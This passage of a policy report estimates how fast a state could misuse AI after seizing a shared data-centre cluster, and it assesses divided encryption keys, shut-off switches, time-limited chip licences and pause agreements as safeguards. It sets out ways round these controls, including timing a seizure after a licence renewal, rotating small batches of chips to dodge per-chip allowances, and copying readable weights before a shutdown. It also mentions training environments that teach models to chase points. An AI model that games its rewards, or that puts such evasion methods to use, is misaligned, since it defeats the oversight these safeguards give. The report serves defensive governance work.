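Cyberattack comes closest to Brundage's short times. An attacker who breaks into a network can steal data almost immediately, but cutting off a city's electricity or water also requires understanding the machinery behind the network, and many operators keep their most important controls off the internet. Most governments that could host a large cluster already have hackers, some of whom may already have access to foreign networks. A seized model would mostly let these governments carry out more attacks in less time.

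Computing power is rarely the obstacle to surveillance. Scaling Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI down to 100,000 H100s gives about 4 trillion tokens a day. In a country of 80 million people, that is 50,000 tokens per person, or about 38,000 words, which is probably more than most people say and write in a day. A government that already collects its citizens' messages and calls could start having a model read them within days. One that doesn't would first have to install equipment to collect them, and perhaps change or ignore the law. The harm also builds up gradually, as the police begin to arrest people or people become afraid to speak.

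Brundage's caveat applies most clearly to weapons work. A model may shorten the design stage, but somebody still has to obtain materials and build and test the weapon, and the model doesn't make experiments run faster. In the nuclear case, a seized cluster would do nothing for a state that lacks enriched uranium. It might help with the preparations that the IAEA's conversion times assume are already complete, such as designing and simulating the non-nuclear parts. Writing software for weapons the host already owns, such as drones, could be much quicker.

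The time needed to seize political power is the hardest to estimate. A coup can succeed in a few days, but it relies on soldiers the plotters already command, and a model adds little. The more worrying possibility is that AI could make a leader less dependent on people who might refuse orders. A government could use copies of the model to replace uncooperative officials, track its opponents and disrupt their communications. To do this, it would have to connect the model to the relevant ministries, databases and equipment while the people being replaced resisted. That is likely to take months, unless the government had brought the model into its administration before the seizure, in which case much of the work would already have been done legally.

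How much the partners could limit the damage by retaking the building also depends on how the host uses the model. Mass surveillance and replacing officials need thousands of copies for as long as they continue, so losing the cluster would stop or severely shrink them. A weapons programme might need only a few dozen copies to help its engineers, and the host could run those on rented chips. Weapons work takes months, so the host would also have the most time to make that move, and the partners could use those months to respond only if they could still find the copies.

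## Training or altering a model on a seized cluster

A host has to do some training if it can't read the weights on the cluster, or if it wants a model with abilities the existing one lacks. A full training run takes much longer than starting a finished model, so the partners have more time to respond. It also needs far more of the cluster, which makes it easier to disrupt.

### How long the computation takes

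Developers measure training computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the number the cluster completes each second:

training time = training computation / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)

Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. It spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so assume that it achieves 40% of that speed. With 100,000 chips, the run takes

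10^26 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

A million chips would finish in about three days.

A host that already has a model may only want to train it further, for example to make it better at using the host's own military software. If this takes a thousandth as much computation, the smaller cluster needs only about 40 minutes. That fraction is an assumption, and a large improvement in ability could require much more computation. Further training can also remove a model's safeguards.

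The full run takes 39 days at 30% of capacity and 23 days at 50%. The type of chip matters more. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that one Nvidia B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, while Huawei's Ascend 910C does the work of about 0.76. The run would take 12 days on 100,000 B200s and 38 days on the same number of 910Cs. Partners who wanted to limit the size of a joint cluster would have to limit its computing power, because a limit on the number of chips would allow a threefold difference in speed.

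### How much computation a leading model needs

Developers usually keep their training computation secret, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's internal figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). So 29 days on 100,000 H100s is a reasonable estimate for many current models and too long for some.

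The largest models may need more. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows exceptions such as Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable released line. Nesov considers a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and guesses that the larger model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. On 100,000 H100s, the first run would last about three months and the second about 14 months. Such guesses can be far off. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov halved an earlier estimate of the computing power behind some Claude Opus models.

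Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

### The largest clusters in 2026

Many clusters are now much larger than 100,000 H100s. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest sites it tracks, all in the United States, and Cottier and Bye's estimates for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The last column is calculated with the formula, again at 40% use.

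| Site | Computing power, in H100s | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 2.0 days |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 2.8 days |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 3.5 days |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 3.8 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 3.8 days |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 81,000 | 36 days |

These times assume that every chip at a site can work on the same run. Epoch AI cautions that the buildings at a site may not be networked together, in which case a run would have to fit into one building or be delayed until new cables were installed. The Huawei figure is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, which correspond to 80 and 21 days respectively.

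Stargate UAE is closer to the case of a foreign host. G42, an Emirati company, owns the site, and OpenAI is to use it. Epoch AI projected that the site would have the capacity of 250,000 H100s in December 2026 and two million in January 2028. Between those dates, the time needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run there would fall from 12 days to about 35 hours.

The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a cluster of 100,000 H100s was about to become the world's largest. Epoch AI expects sites with the computing power of 3.5 million or more H100s around the end of 2027, and one of those could complete 10^26 FLOP in 20 hours. Partners who planned their response around a month of computation would have to revise the plan every time the cluster grew.

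### Why training is easier to disrupt

Running a model takes so few chips that the partners would have to disable almost the whole cluster to prevent it. Training a new model takes far more. If a shut-off switch disabled 99% of a 100,000-chip cluster, the remaining 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years for a 10^26 FLOP training run, but about three days for the further training. A switch that mostly works would therefore prevent the host from training a new model, but not from running or altering an existing one.

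A long training run is also hard to power in secret. The host would have to supply a 100,000-chip cluster with its full 150 megawatts for a month, and other governments could see that the site was working. Cottier and Bye relied partly on satellite images of turning fans and vapour above a cooling tower to judge that buildings at Huawei's site were running. Governments couldn't tell from such images whether the chips were training a model or doing other work.

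### Why real projects take longer

The formula gives the time for one run that succeeds at the first attempt, with the data and code ready. Few projects meet all these conditions. A faulty chip or cable can stop a run that is spread across thousands of machines, but engineers save copies of the unfinished model, so they can usually restart without losing much progress. A poor choice of data or settings can waste more time, because the problem may not show until late in the run. If the host had to start again halfway through, training would take 43 days instead of 29.

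Data can make a larger difference than equipment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and designs from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. A host whose data was a third as efficient as the partners' would need 87 days on the smaller cluster instead of 29. The host could download the public datasets, though, and the experiment didn't measure how much better leading companies' private data is. Its largest runs were also ten million times smaller than 10^26 FLOP.

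Small tests can overstate or understate how much a method will help at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements do little in a small run and much more in a large one. In Davidson's invented example, a method saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A host without the original team's results would have to repeat some of their experiments at large scale or risk the final run on untested choices.

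Those experiments compete with the final run for chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lists other work that goes into a more capable model, including generating and filtering data and running the company's own AI assistants. If all this work took four-fifths of a seized cluster throughout, the final run would get the remaining fifth and take almost five months.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a new model to predict text. The model then needs reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. This can improve a model greatly. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores of three OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 127,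 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than all three but scored only 137. A host that stopped after pretraining would miss much of what makes current models useful and dangerous.

Extra chips don't always speed up reinforcement learning, because the model has to finish a task before it can learn from the score. If training needs 500 rounds, each building on the last, and each round takes an hour because some of its tasks do, then training would take about three weeks on either 100,000 chips or a million.

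The tasks run in simulated settings called environments, which somebody has to build and check. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of them, and that a mistake in how an environment awards points can teach a model to pursue points instead of doing the task properly, or to misbehave in other ways. Finding the environments on the cluster would save a host a great deal of work, because writing its own might take months and leave it with a model it couldn't control.

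The host may also lose the people who know how to do all this. One experienced engineer can probably start a finished model, but a large training project relies on many specialists, some of whom remember why earlier runs went wrong. The foreign staff of a joint project would probably leave or be sent home, and some of the host's own citizens might refuse to help. A government can force people to come to work, but it would struggle to tell whether a researcher was stuck or stalling.

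### What makes them shorter

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train a model. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent gain in models' ability to them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 make pretraining about three times as efficient. If that is right, a model that once took three months to pretrain on 100,000 H100s would now take one month. A host that seized a cluster where its partners had been using these methods wouldn't have to discover them, since the training code would be there too.

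An unfinished model can save even more time. If a 10^26 run is 80% complete when the host takes over, and the host can read the latest saved copy, finishing the run takes six days instead of the 29 needed to start from scratch. Most of the work is already done, as it is with uranium enriched to 5%. If partners encrypt finished models but leave these copies readable, the file more useful to the host would be unprotected for much of the year.

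The public may not know how far a project has come. Anthropic had three unreleased models by November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the newest scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. A host that seized a developer's cluster could find a stronger model than any its partners' defenders had tested against.

AI can also do part of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes models that increasingly help build their successors. Researchers disagree about how much time this saves. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, attributed 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, because the company would also have given its researchers more chips for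 experiments.

Tadepalli uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and K is the computing power for experiments:

rate of progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

Ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if computing power stays the same, but only about a quarter faster if computing power also falls to a tenth. A host could run thousands of AI researchers on a seized cluster, but they would soon be waiting for chips, and running them would leave fewer chips for experiments. The exponents behind these estimates are uncertain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities that matter for such research are getting harder to measure, so the partners could easily underestimate how much AI would help a host.

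### Time to misuse by starting point

The table assumes a cluster of 100,000 H100s and a host that has prepared a cyberattack, which is the fastest serious use. The attack itself adds hours or days. The computing times come from the formula, while the times to misuse are rough guesses that allow for the delays above.

A larger cluster would not shorten the longer estimates much. Ten times as many chips would take 26 days off a full training run, but most of a nine-month project is work other than that run. Whether the host can read the model weights matters far more. If it can't, it could need about as long as North Korea took to reprocess its fuel, which would give the partners a realistic chance to respond. This holds only if the host wants a better model than it can download.

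| What the host has | Computing time | Time to misuse | What changes the estimate most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished model with readable weights | None | Hours to days | How well the targets are defended |
| A finished model that needs further training | 40 minutes | Days to weeks | Whether suitable data and environments are ready |
| A readable copy of a run that is 80% complete | 6 days | 1–3 months | How much reinforcement learning is left |
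| Code, data and most of the staff, but no readable weights | 29 days | 3–9 months | How many runs and experiments fail |
| Chips only, for a new leading model | 29 days or more | A year or more | Whether the host can recruit an experienced team |
| Chips only, with a downloaded model | None | Hours to days | Whether the downloaded model is capable enough |

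## A proposed joint AI project with shut-off switches and divided keys

A host that has to train its own model needs much longer than one that finds readable weights, so partners gain a lot of time if they can keep the weights unreadable or stop the chips. Forethought's January 2026 proposal for a joint project includes measures intended to do both.

### Nine founders and one main host

The proposal would set up an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The original Intelsat built and ran a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how Intelsat's member states invested and voted according to how much they used the network, and how a private company created by the US government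 managed it for its first 15 years.

Five of the nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The US would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy 23%, though companies would get no vote. The last 10% would go to countries that had agreed not to train leading models themselves.

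Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the project's computing power would be in the US and half in other founding countries. Forethought expects these terms to make the project more attractive to the US, but the US would also have more computing power on its territory to seize than any other host.

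The leaders of all nine founding states would have access to shut-off switches in the data centres, to guard against a US takeover of the centres after the project has created AGI. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights so that unlocking them required two-thirds of the founders.

Both safeguards have to work without a shareholder vote, because the proposal's draft treaty counts enforcement as a major decision and the US could use its 52% to block any action against itself. The draft mentions neither the switches nor the encryption, so somebody would still have to write the rules for using them. Forethought presents the whole plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

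### How divided keys work

Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key, a random number nearly 80 digits long. The founders therefore only have to divide the key, not the weights themselves. Forethought suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing, a method named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir.

The method is simplest when two states must agree. If the key is 7, each state receives one point on a straight line whose height at x = 0 is 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. The first state gets the height at x = 1, which is 10, the second gets 13 at x = 2, and the third gets 16 at x = 3. Any two states can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One state alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can have any height at x = 0.

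To require six states, the project replaces the line with a curve that only six points can determine:

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

K is the key, and the five numbers a₁ to a₅ are random. The nine founders receive the values f(1) to f(9). Five founders who pool their values still can't rule out any possible key. (Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing each value by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives nothing away.)

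The project would use the method as follows:

1. A secure machine encrypts the weights with a new random key.
2. The machine calculates nine shares of the key and sends one to each founder, who keeps it at home.
3. The machine erases the key.
4. When the project needs the weights, at least six founders send their shares to a secure machine, which recalculates the key and decrypts the file.

The US would need five of the other eight founders to unlock the model, and any four founders could block this by refusing. The other eight could unlock the model without the US. If they kept an encrypted copy abroad, they could run it on their half of the computing power after a seizure while the US was still locked out. This improves on the 1946 plan for nuclear plants, under which the other countries could at best have kept pace with the host.

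The founders could lose up to three shares and still recover the weights. If they lost four, the project would lose its own model. A spare key would prevent that, but anyone who stole it could unlock the weights alone.

### The limit of divided keys

Divided keys protect weights only while they are in storage, because the founders have already unlocked any model that is running. The project plans to sell access to its models, so some would probably be running in the US day and night. A host that took over on an ordinary day would not need its partners' keys to use those models. Training has the same weakness, since the cluster has to read and change the weights continuously.

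The method therefore works best for backup copies and for finished models that the project has decided not to use yet. These unused models could include the project's most dangerous one, if the founders are cautious enough to lock it away.

Better chips could extend the protection to running models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-resistant security processor to AI chips. A country could then run a partner's model privately without being able to extract the weights or remove the safeguards. But the paper notes that an attacker might need to break into only one device to extract a powerful model, and a large cluster contains many thousands of devices.

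Keys are also more useful when the partners can shut off the machines. Cutting the power erases the readable weights from the chips' working memory, leaving the host with only the encrypted file. The partners would have to act before the host copied the readable weights elsewhere, and copying them could take less than half an hour.

### Who may stop the cluster

Forethought doesn't specify whether each founder could use the switch alone. That would be the fastest arrangement, because only one government would have to decide, but it would also let the most nervous of the nine governments stop the project.

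Suppose each state has a 5% chance each year of stopping the cluster wrongly, for example because of a false intelligence report. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37, or 37%

Wrongful stops would then happen about once every two or three years on average. Requiring several states to agree makes them much less likely, but it also makes a real seizure harder to stop. The last column of the table assumes that each of the host's eight partners has a 50% chance of deciding in time.

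| States needed | Wrongful stop in a given year | Real seizure stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 7% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 64% |

Requiring two or three states seems sensible on these figures, but it would work less well in practice than it does in the table, because the governments would not decide independently. Five of the nine share intelligence, so one bad report could mislead several of them at once. In a real seizure, they might all hesitate for the same reason, such as their reliance on American military protection.

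Requiring several states to agree to a shutdown also slows the response, since the cluster keeps running until the last required government has decided. If three governments took a day to agree, they would be in time to prevent a training run but too late to stop the host from copying a model.

The harm from a wrongful stop depends on whether the switch pauses the chips or destroys them. At Hyperstack's rental price of $2 per chip per hour, pausing 100,000 H100s for a week would waste about $34 million, which a project of this size could absorb. Destroying the chips would probably cost billions of dollars each time, and as with the self-disabling centrifuges proposed for Natanz, a mistake could not be corrected. Governments would therefore be much quicker to use a reversible switch.

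The US would also have access to the switches, including those in data centres abroad. If it bypassed the switches at home, it could seize its own half of the project and turn off the other half. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger, in which a country defeats the controls on its own chips and then refuses to approve everyone else's. Requiring at least two states to agree would prevent the US from turning off the other half alone.

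A partner could also threaten to use its switch in an unrelated dispute. The threatened country would not welcome this, but Aarne and Petrie see some value in such leverage, because countries that are behind in AI could use it to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.

According to a footnote to the proposal, the US might not accept foreign switches. The footnote suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership matched the shareholdings, the US would still have 52,000 of every 100,000 chips after all the other owners destroyed theirs. If these were H100s, they would be enough to run 1,625 copies of Kimi K3, or to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 56 days. The milder version would stop the host from using its partners' chips, but it would do little to prevent misuse.

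### Licences that run out

If a shut-off switch waits for a command from abroad, the host country could block the command by cutting the cables. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a design in which several foreign countries regularly send signed messages to the data centres in the US, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. Cutting the cables would then stop the cluster.

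In Bostrom's example, two-thirds of the countries together can halt the data centres. With eight partners, six would have to stop sending messages, so the data centres would need them from at least three countries to keep running.

A time-limited licence applies the same idea to each chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts it needs. The licence is a digital file that states how much the chip may do. A meter in the chip keeps count, and another mechanism slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The issuer signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature to detect forgeries. The licence also carries a serial number to prevent reuse and the number of the chip it is meant for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such licences as a pause button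 that governments could use even after the chips are in place.

With licences, the partners don't have to agree on a response to a breach. If they disagree about renewing a cluster's licences, the chips stop. When governments disagreed about North Korea and Iran, they did nothing, and the breach continued. Licences limit the response time R to the length of the licence, so the partners meet the timing condition if the licence is shorter than B, the time the breach takes.

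A host that knew when the licence was renewed would seize the cluster just after a renewal, much as a government that knows the inspection calendar would divert uranium just after a visit. The table shows what the host could finish before the licence expired, using the earlier estimates for 100,000 H100s and a two-terabyte model.

| Licence length | What the host could finish |
|---|---|
| 90 days | Three training runs of 10^26 FLOP |
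| 30 days | One such run |
| 1 week | The last fifth of a run that was 80% complete |
| 1 day | A break-in like those in AISI's hardest test |
| 1 hour | Copying readable weights out of the building |

Aarne and Petrie mention periods of one to three months, after which a chip locks unless its owner installs the latest approved software. This is frequent enough to keep every chip on the current version of an international set of rules, which is their purpose, but far too slow to stop a host that already has a model it can run. Even an hourly licence would leave enough time to copy the weights, so licences can't replace encryption.

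*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes chips that record how much work they have done and halt when they have used up their allowance. This would limit a large training run, which needs all the chips at once. But if each of 100,000 H100s had an allowance for one day's work, a host that needed only 32 of them to run a copy of Kimi K3 could use one group of 32 after another and keep it running for 3,125 days, or more than eight years. To limit this kind of use, the licence also needs an expiry date, and the chip needs a clock that the host can't change.

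Shorter licences cause more accidental stops. If each renewal has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, a cluster that renews daily has about a 4% chance of at least one failure in a year. With hourly renewal, the chance is 58%. Letting chips store several licences in advance, as the firmware design recommends, would prevent most of these interruptions, but it would also give a host that seized the cluster more time to use it before the licences ran out.

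The partners must also decide how many signatures a renewal needs. Aarne and Petrie worry that one country could coerce the others by refusing to sign. They suggest letting a majority extend the current software approval, and in the simplest version one signature would be enough. That version would not protect against seizure, because the host could sign for itself. If a majority of the nine founders had to sign, the US would need four partners to sign with it to keep the chips running.

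Licences limit only the chips that require them, so a host that got a readable copy of the weights out of the joint cluster could run the model on ordinary chips indefinitely.

### The state of the hardware

O'Gara and colleagues described research on licensing for AI chips as "nascent" in 2025. The basic idea is already in commercial use. Intel On Demand sells licences that unlock extra functions on some Intel processors. But a scheme that makes customers pay for features doesn't have to withstand a government that has seized the building.

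Opinions differ on how long a stronger version would take. The 2024 firmware design was meant for manufacturers to introduce within a year, ideally through a software update to chips already sold. O'Gara and colleagues warn that major changes to the chips could take several years to reach production. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security features to be too weak for agreements between rival states, partly because chip companies rush to release new products. They think a basic international system could grow fairly quickly, but a very reliable one would take longer.

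In 2026, US politicians and companies were mainly concerned with finding smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills that Congress was considering for its annual defence bill, would require a way to check where advanced chips are. The US semiconductor industry's association called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). At the end of November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the US that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

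These measures help the US keep track of chips in other countries, whereas Forethought's proposal needs a way for other countries to stop chips in the US. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 covers only chips that leave the country, and it gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Still, if Nvidia can build reliable location checks, it will have solved some of the problems the proposal faces, such as how to store a secret in a chip so that the chip's owner can't read it.

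### When the host has the chips

The main objection to all these mechanisms is that the host has the chips and can take its time attacking them. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to avoid discovery from those who will spend heavily and don't care who notices. A host that has openly seized a cluster is in the second group. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could fully trust tamper protection without some supervision, and after a seizure there would be no inspectors left to provide it.

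It is therefore safer to treat a licence as a delay. The chips stop when it expires and stay stopped until the host's engineers defeat the mechanism, and nobody knows how long that would take.

The delay would probably be longer for developing new models than for using existing ones. According to Aarne and Petrie, breaking limits on development would require compromising many chips, but a few would be enough to run or adjust an existing model. If each chip needed skilled work by hand, the host might have a few dozen working long before it had the tens of thousands it would need for training.

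The host could also start before the seizure by buying the same type of chip and studying it for years. The US would have a further advantage because Nvidia is an American company, and the other partners might reasonably suspect that American engineers had left a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two groups of countries could each supply a security processor, and that the chip would lock if the processors disagreed.

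They also propose that inspectors thoroughly examine a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in 1,000. If a manufacturer has secretly altered n chips, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detection is 63% for 1,000 altered chips, but only 3% for 32 altered chips, which are enough to run one copy of Kimi K3. Sampling would almost certainly expose an attempt to prepare a whole cluster for training, but would probably miss a small batch meant for running a stolen model.

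Another option is to keep the computing power away from the most powerful host. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a joint project of mid-sized powers without the US or China. They want it to use as little computing power in non-member countries as possible, partly because whoever runs a data centre could tamper with the models inside, though they accept that better hardware security might change this. The project would be much smaller than one that included the US. By their figures, the other G7 countries had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the US. Each member would also still host any of the project's computing power on its own territory.

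### Making seizure expensive instead

Bostrom relies mainly on property rights. In the open global investment model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide buy shares in them. Even rivals of the US could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government could still regulate the companies and stop them from releasing dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalise them, tax away their profits or force foreigners to sell.

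Several barriers would back up the promise. Governments could write it into laws and treaties. The companies could place some of their intellectual property in overseas holding companies, borrowing from the methods that oil and mining firms use in unstable countries. They could also put data centres and model weights abroad. If the US broke its word, other governments could seize whatever was on their territory. Bostrom lists the signed-message switch as a possible addition.

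The most distinctive barrier to a government takeover is the shareholders. If rich and influential Americans own part of the company, they would lose money in a takeover and can be expected to fight it. Bostrom also argues that property law may be more trustworthy than an organisation invented for AGI, because courts and companies have relied on it for so long. A company is also quicker to set up, since private companies already develop the leading models. He concedes that an Intelsat-style project might seem more legitimate and give other countries a better deal on tax.

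Bostrom recognises that the barriers might fail. An AGI company could make enormous profits, put many people out of work and become central to national security, all of which would make it a tempting target for a government takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. Read literally, the Act could bring AGI development under government control without formal nationalisation or seizure of the shares, but whether that would work in practice is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

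Spreading assets abroad is also less effective for AI than for oil. A government that seizes one oilfield doesn't get the oil in another country, but one readable copy of the weights gives it the whole model. A second copy in Canada would keep the model available to the partners but wouldn't stop the host from using its own. Data centres abroad are more useful because they reduce the number of chips the host can seize.

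The legal and financial barriers do not slow a host down once it controls the building. Investors could sue, but a court case takes months or years, and a prepared host with a running model needs only hours or days to misuse it. The barriers have to work before a seizure, by giving a government reason to think it would lose more than it gained. That is plausible while the government still worries about investors and judges, but much less so if it believes that AGI will soon make it too powerful to need either. The barriers are probably better than a switch against slower forms of takeover, such as a special tax or pressure on foreign shareholders to sell, because few governments would shut down a data centre over a tax bill.

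## Proposed AI pauses built around breakout time

Under some proposals for controlling AI, rival countries, usually the United States and China, would agree to pause or slow AI development while keeping their own chips and models rather than sharing a cluster. The main danger is then secret cheating, not seizure. But these proposals contain the most explicit reasoning about breakout time in AI, including an attempt to calculate it.

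### How quickly inspectors must notice

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied how governments have checked compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement. Baker argued that countries in an AI treaty would also have to "quickly and reliably catch defectors". Otherwise, governments would be more tempted to cheat, some would cheat because they expected others to, and probably nobody would stop them.

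How quickly a breach must be detected depends on how long the violator needs to gain an advantage from it. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and Russia later developed one in secret. By Baker's account, the United States accused Russia about five years after development began. Russia apparently needed another two years to finish testing the missile, and five years after the accusation it had reportedly deployed fewer than 100. Detection was slow, but it probably came before Russia gained much advantage.

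Baker's estimate of the cost of inspecting AI chips also depends on a slow breach. Suppose a serious violation needs M of the world's N advanced chips, and inspectors examine chips at random. To have a probability p of finding at least one of the M chips in each round of inspection, with F rounds a year, they must examine

F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

chips a year. With 10,000 offending chips among 2.5 billion, a 90% chance of detection takes about 580,000 checks per round. Baker assumed that a violation would occupy the chips for a year, so one round a year would be enough. That seemed manageable, since by Baker's rough count the IAEA already checks about 165,000 items and seals a year. If the violation took only a week, inspectors would need 52 rounds, or about 30 million checks.

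Baker was cautiously optimistic about verifying limits on large training runs, provided governments first developed ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited system they could expand later. He did not extend this optimism to using finished models, which takes far fewer chips.

### Keeping dangerous AI two to three years away

The September 2026 proposal for an enforceable halt to AI development, posted on LessWrong, bases its limits on how long a developer that broke them would need to build dangerous AI. Just as the 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran a year away from having enough material for a bomb, an AI agreement would keep every developer at least two to three years away from dangerous AI. The proposal defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or enable someone to attack people with biological weapons.

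The agreement would limit both the most capable model anyone may have and the number of chips any one owner may hold. Negotiators could trade one limit against the other. In the proposal's example, allowing GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give about the same breakout time as allowing the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many chips. The Iran deal involved a similar trade-off between stored uranium and centrifuges.

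The proposal calls for a wide margin because AI, unlike stored uranium, speeds up its own development. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates this acceleration on a scale from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, covering the whole scale takes 18 months, but Gan's formula gives almost ten months for the first fifth and about three weeks for the last. A limit at 60% of the scale would leave a cheater about two months from the top, and a limit at 80% about three weeks. Even a limit at the bottom would leave only 18 months, so a margin of two to three years would require a stricter limit or fewer chips. These figures come from assumptions, chiefly that research becomes ten times as productive between the bottom and the top, and that the supply of chips keeps growing.

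The proposal describes its target breakout time of two to three years as somewhat arbitrary. The aim is to be confident of at least one year, so that slow institutions have time to react. Because the estimates are so uncertain, the proposal favors planning for three years and getting one over planning for one and getting four months.

This target is hard to reach given how advanced AI already is. The author thinks fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, and therefore suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1. Models that anyone can download would remain, and the author estimates that these are six to eight months behind. Adding that lag to the one to two years gives a margin of 18 to 32 months, so the agreement would probably need tight limits on chips as well. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm that a government had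 destroyed every copy of a model.

The limits would have to change over time. If someone published a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority might order the best permitted model destroyed and go back to the previous one. If someone released the weights of a model above the limit, the authority would reduce the number of chips each owner could hold. The United States and China would have to let an outside authority keep taking their valuable models and chips, which seems much harder to negotiate than fixed limits like those in the Iran deal.

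### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan models whether an agreement like "Plan A" could last. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published this plan in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its chips, inspectors count them, and training takes place only in audited data centres.

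Gan imagines a leading country and a follower about six months behind. Both pause, and then the follower secretly resumes. Gan asks how soon it would catch up.

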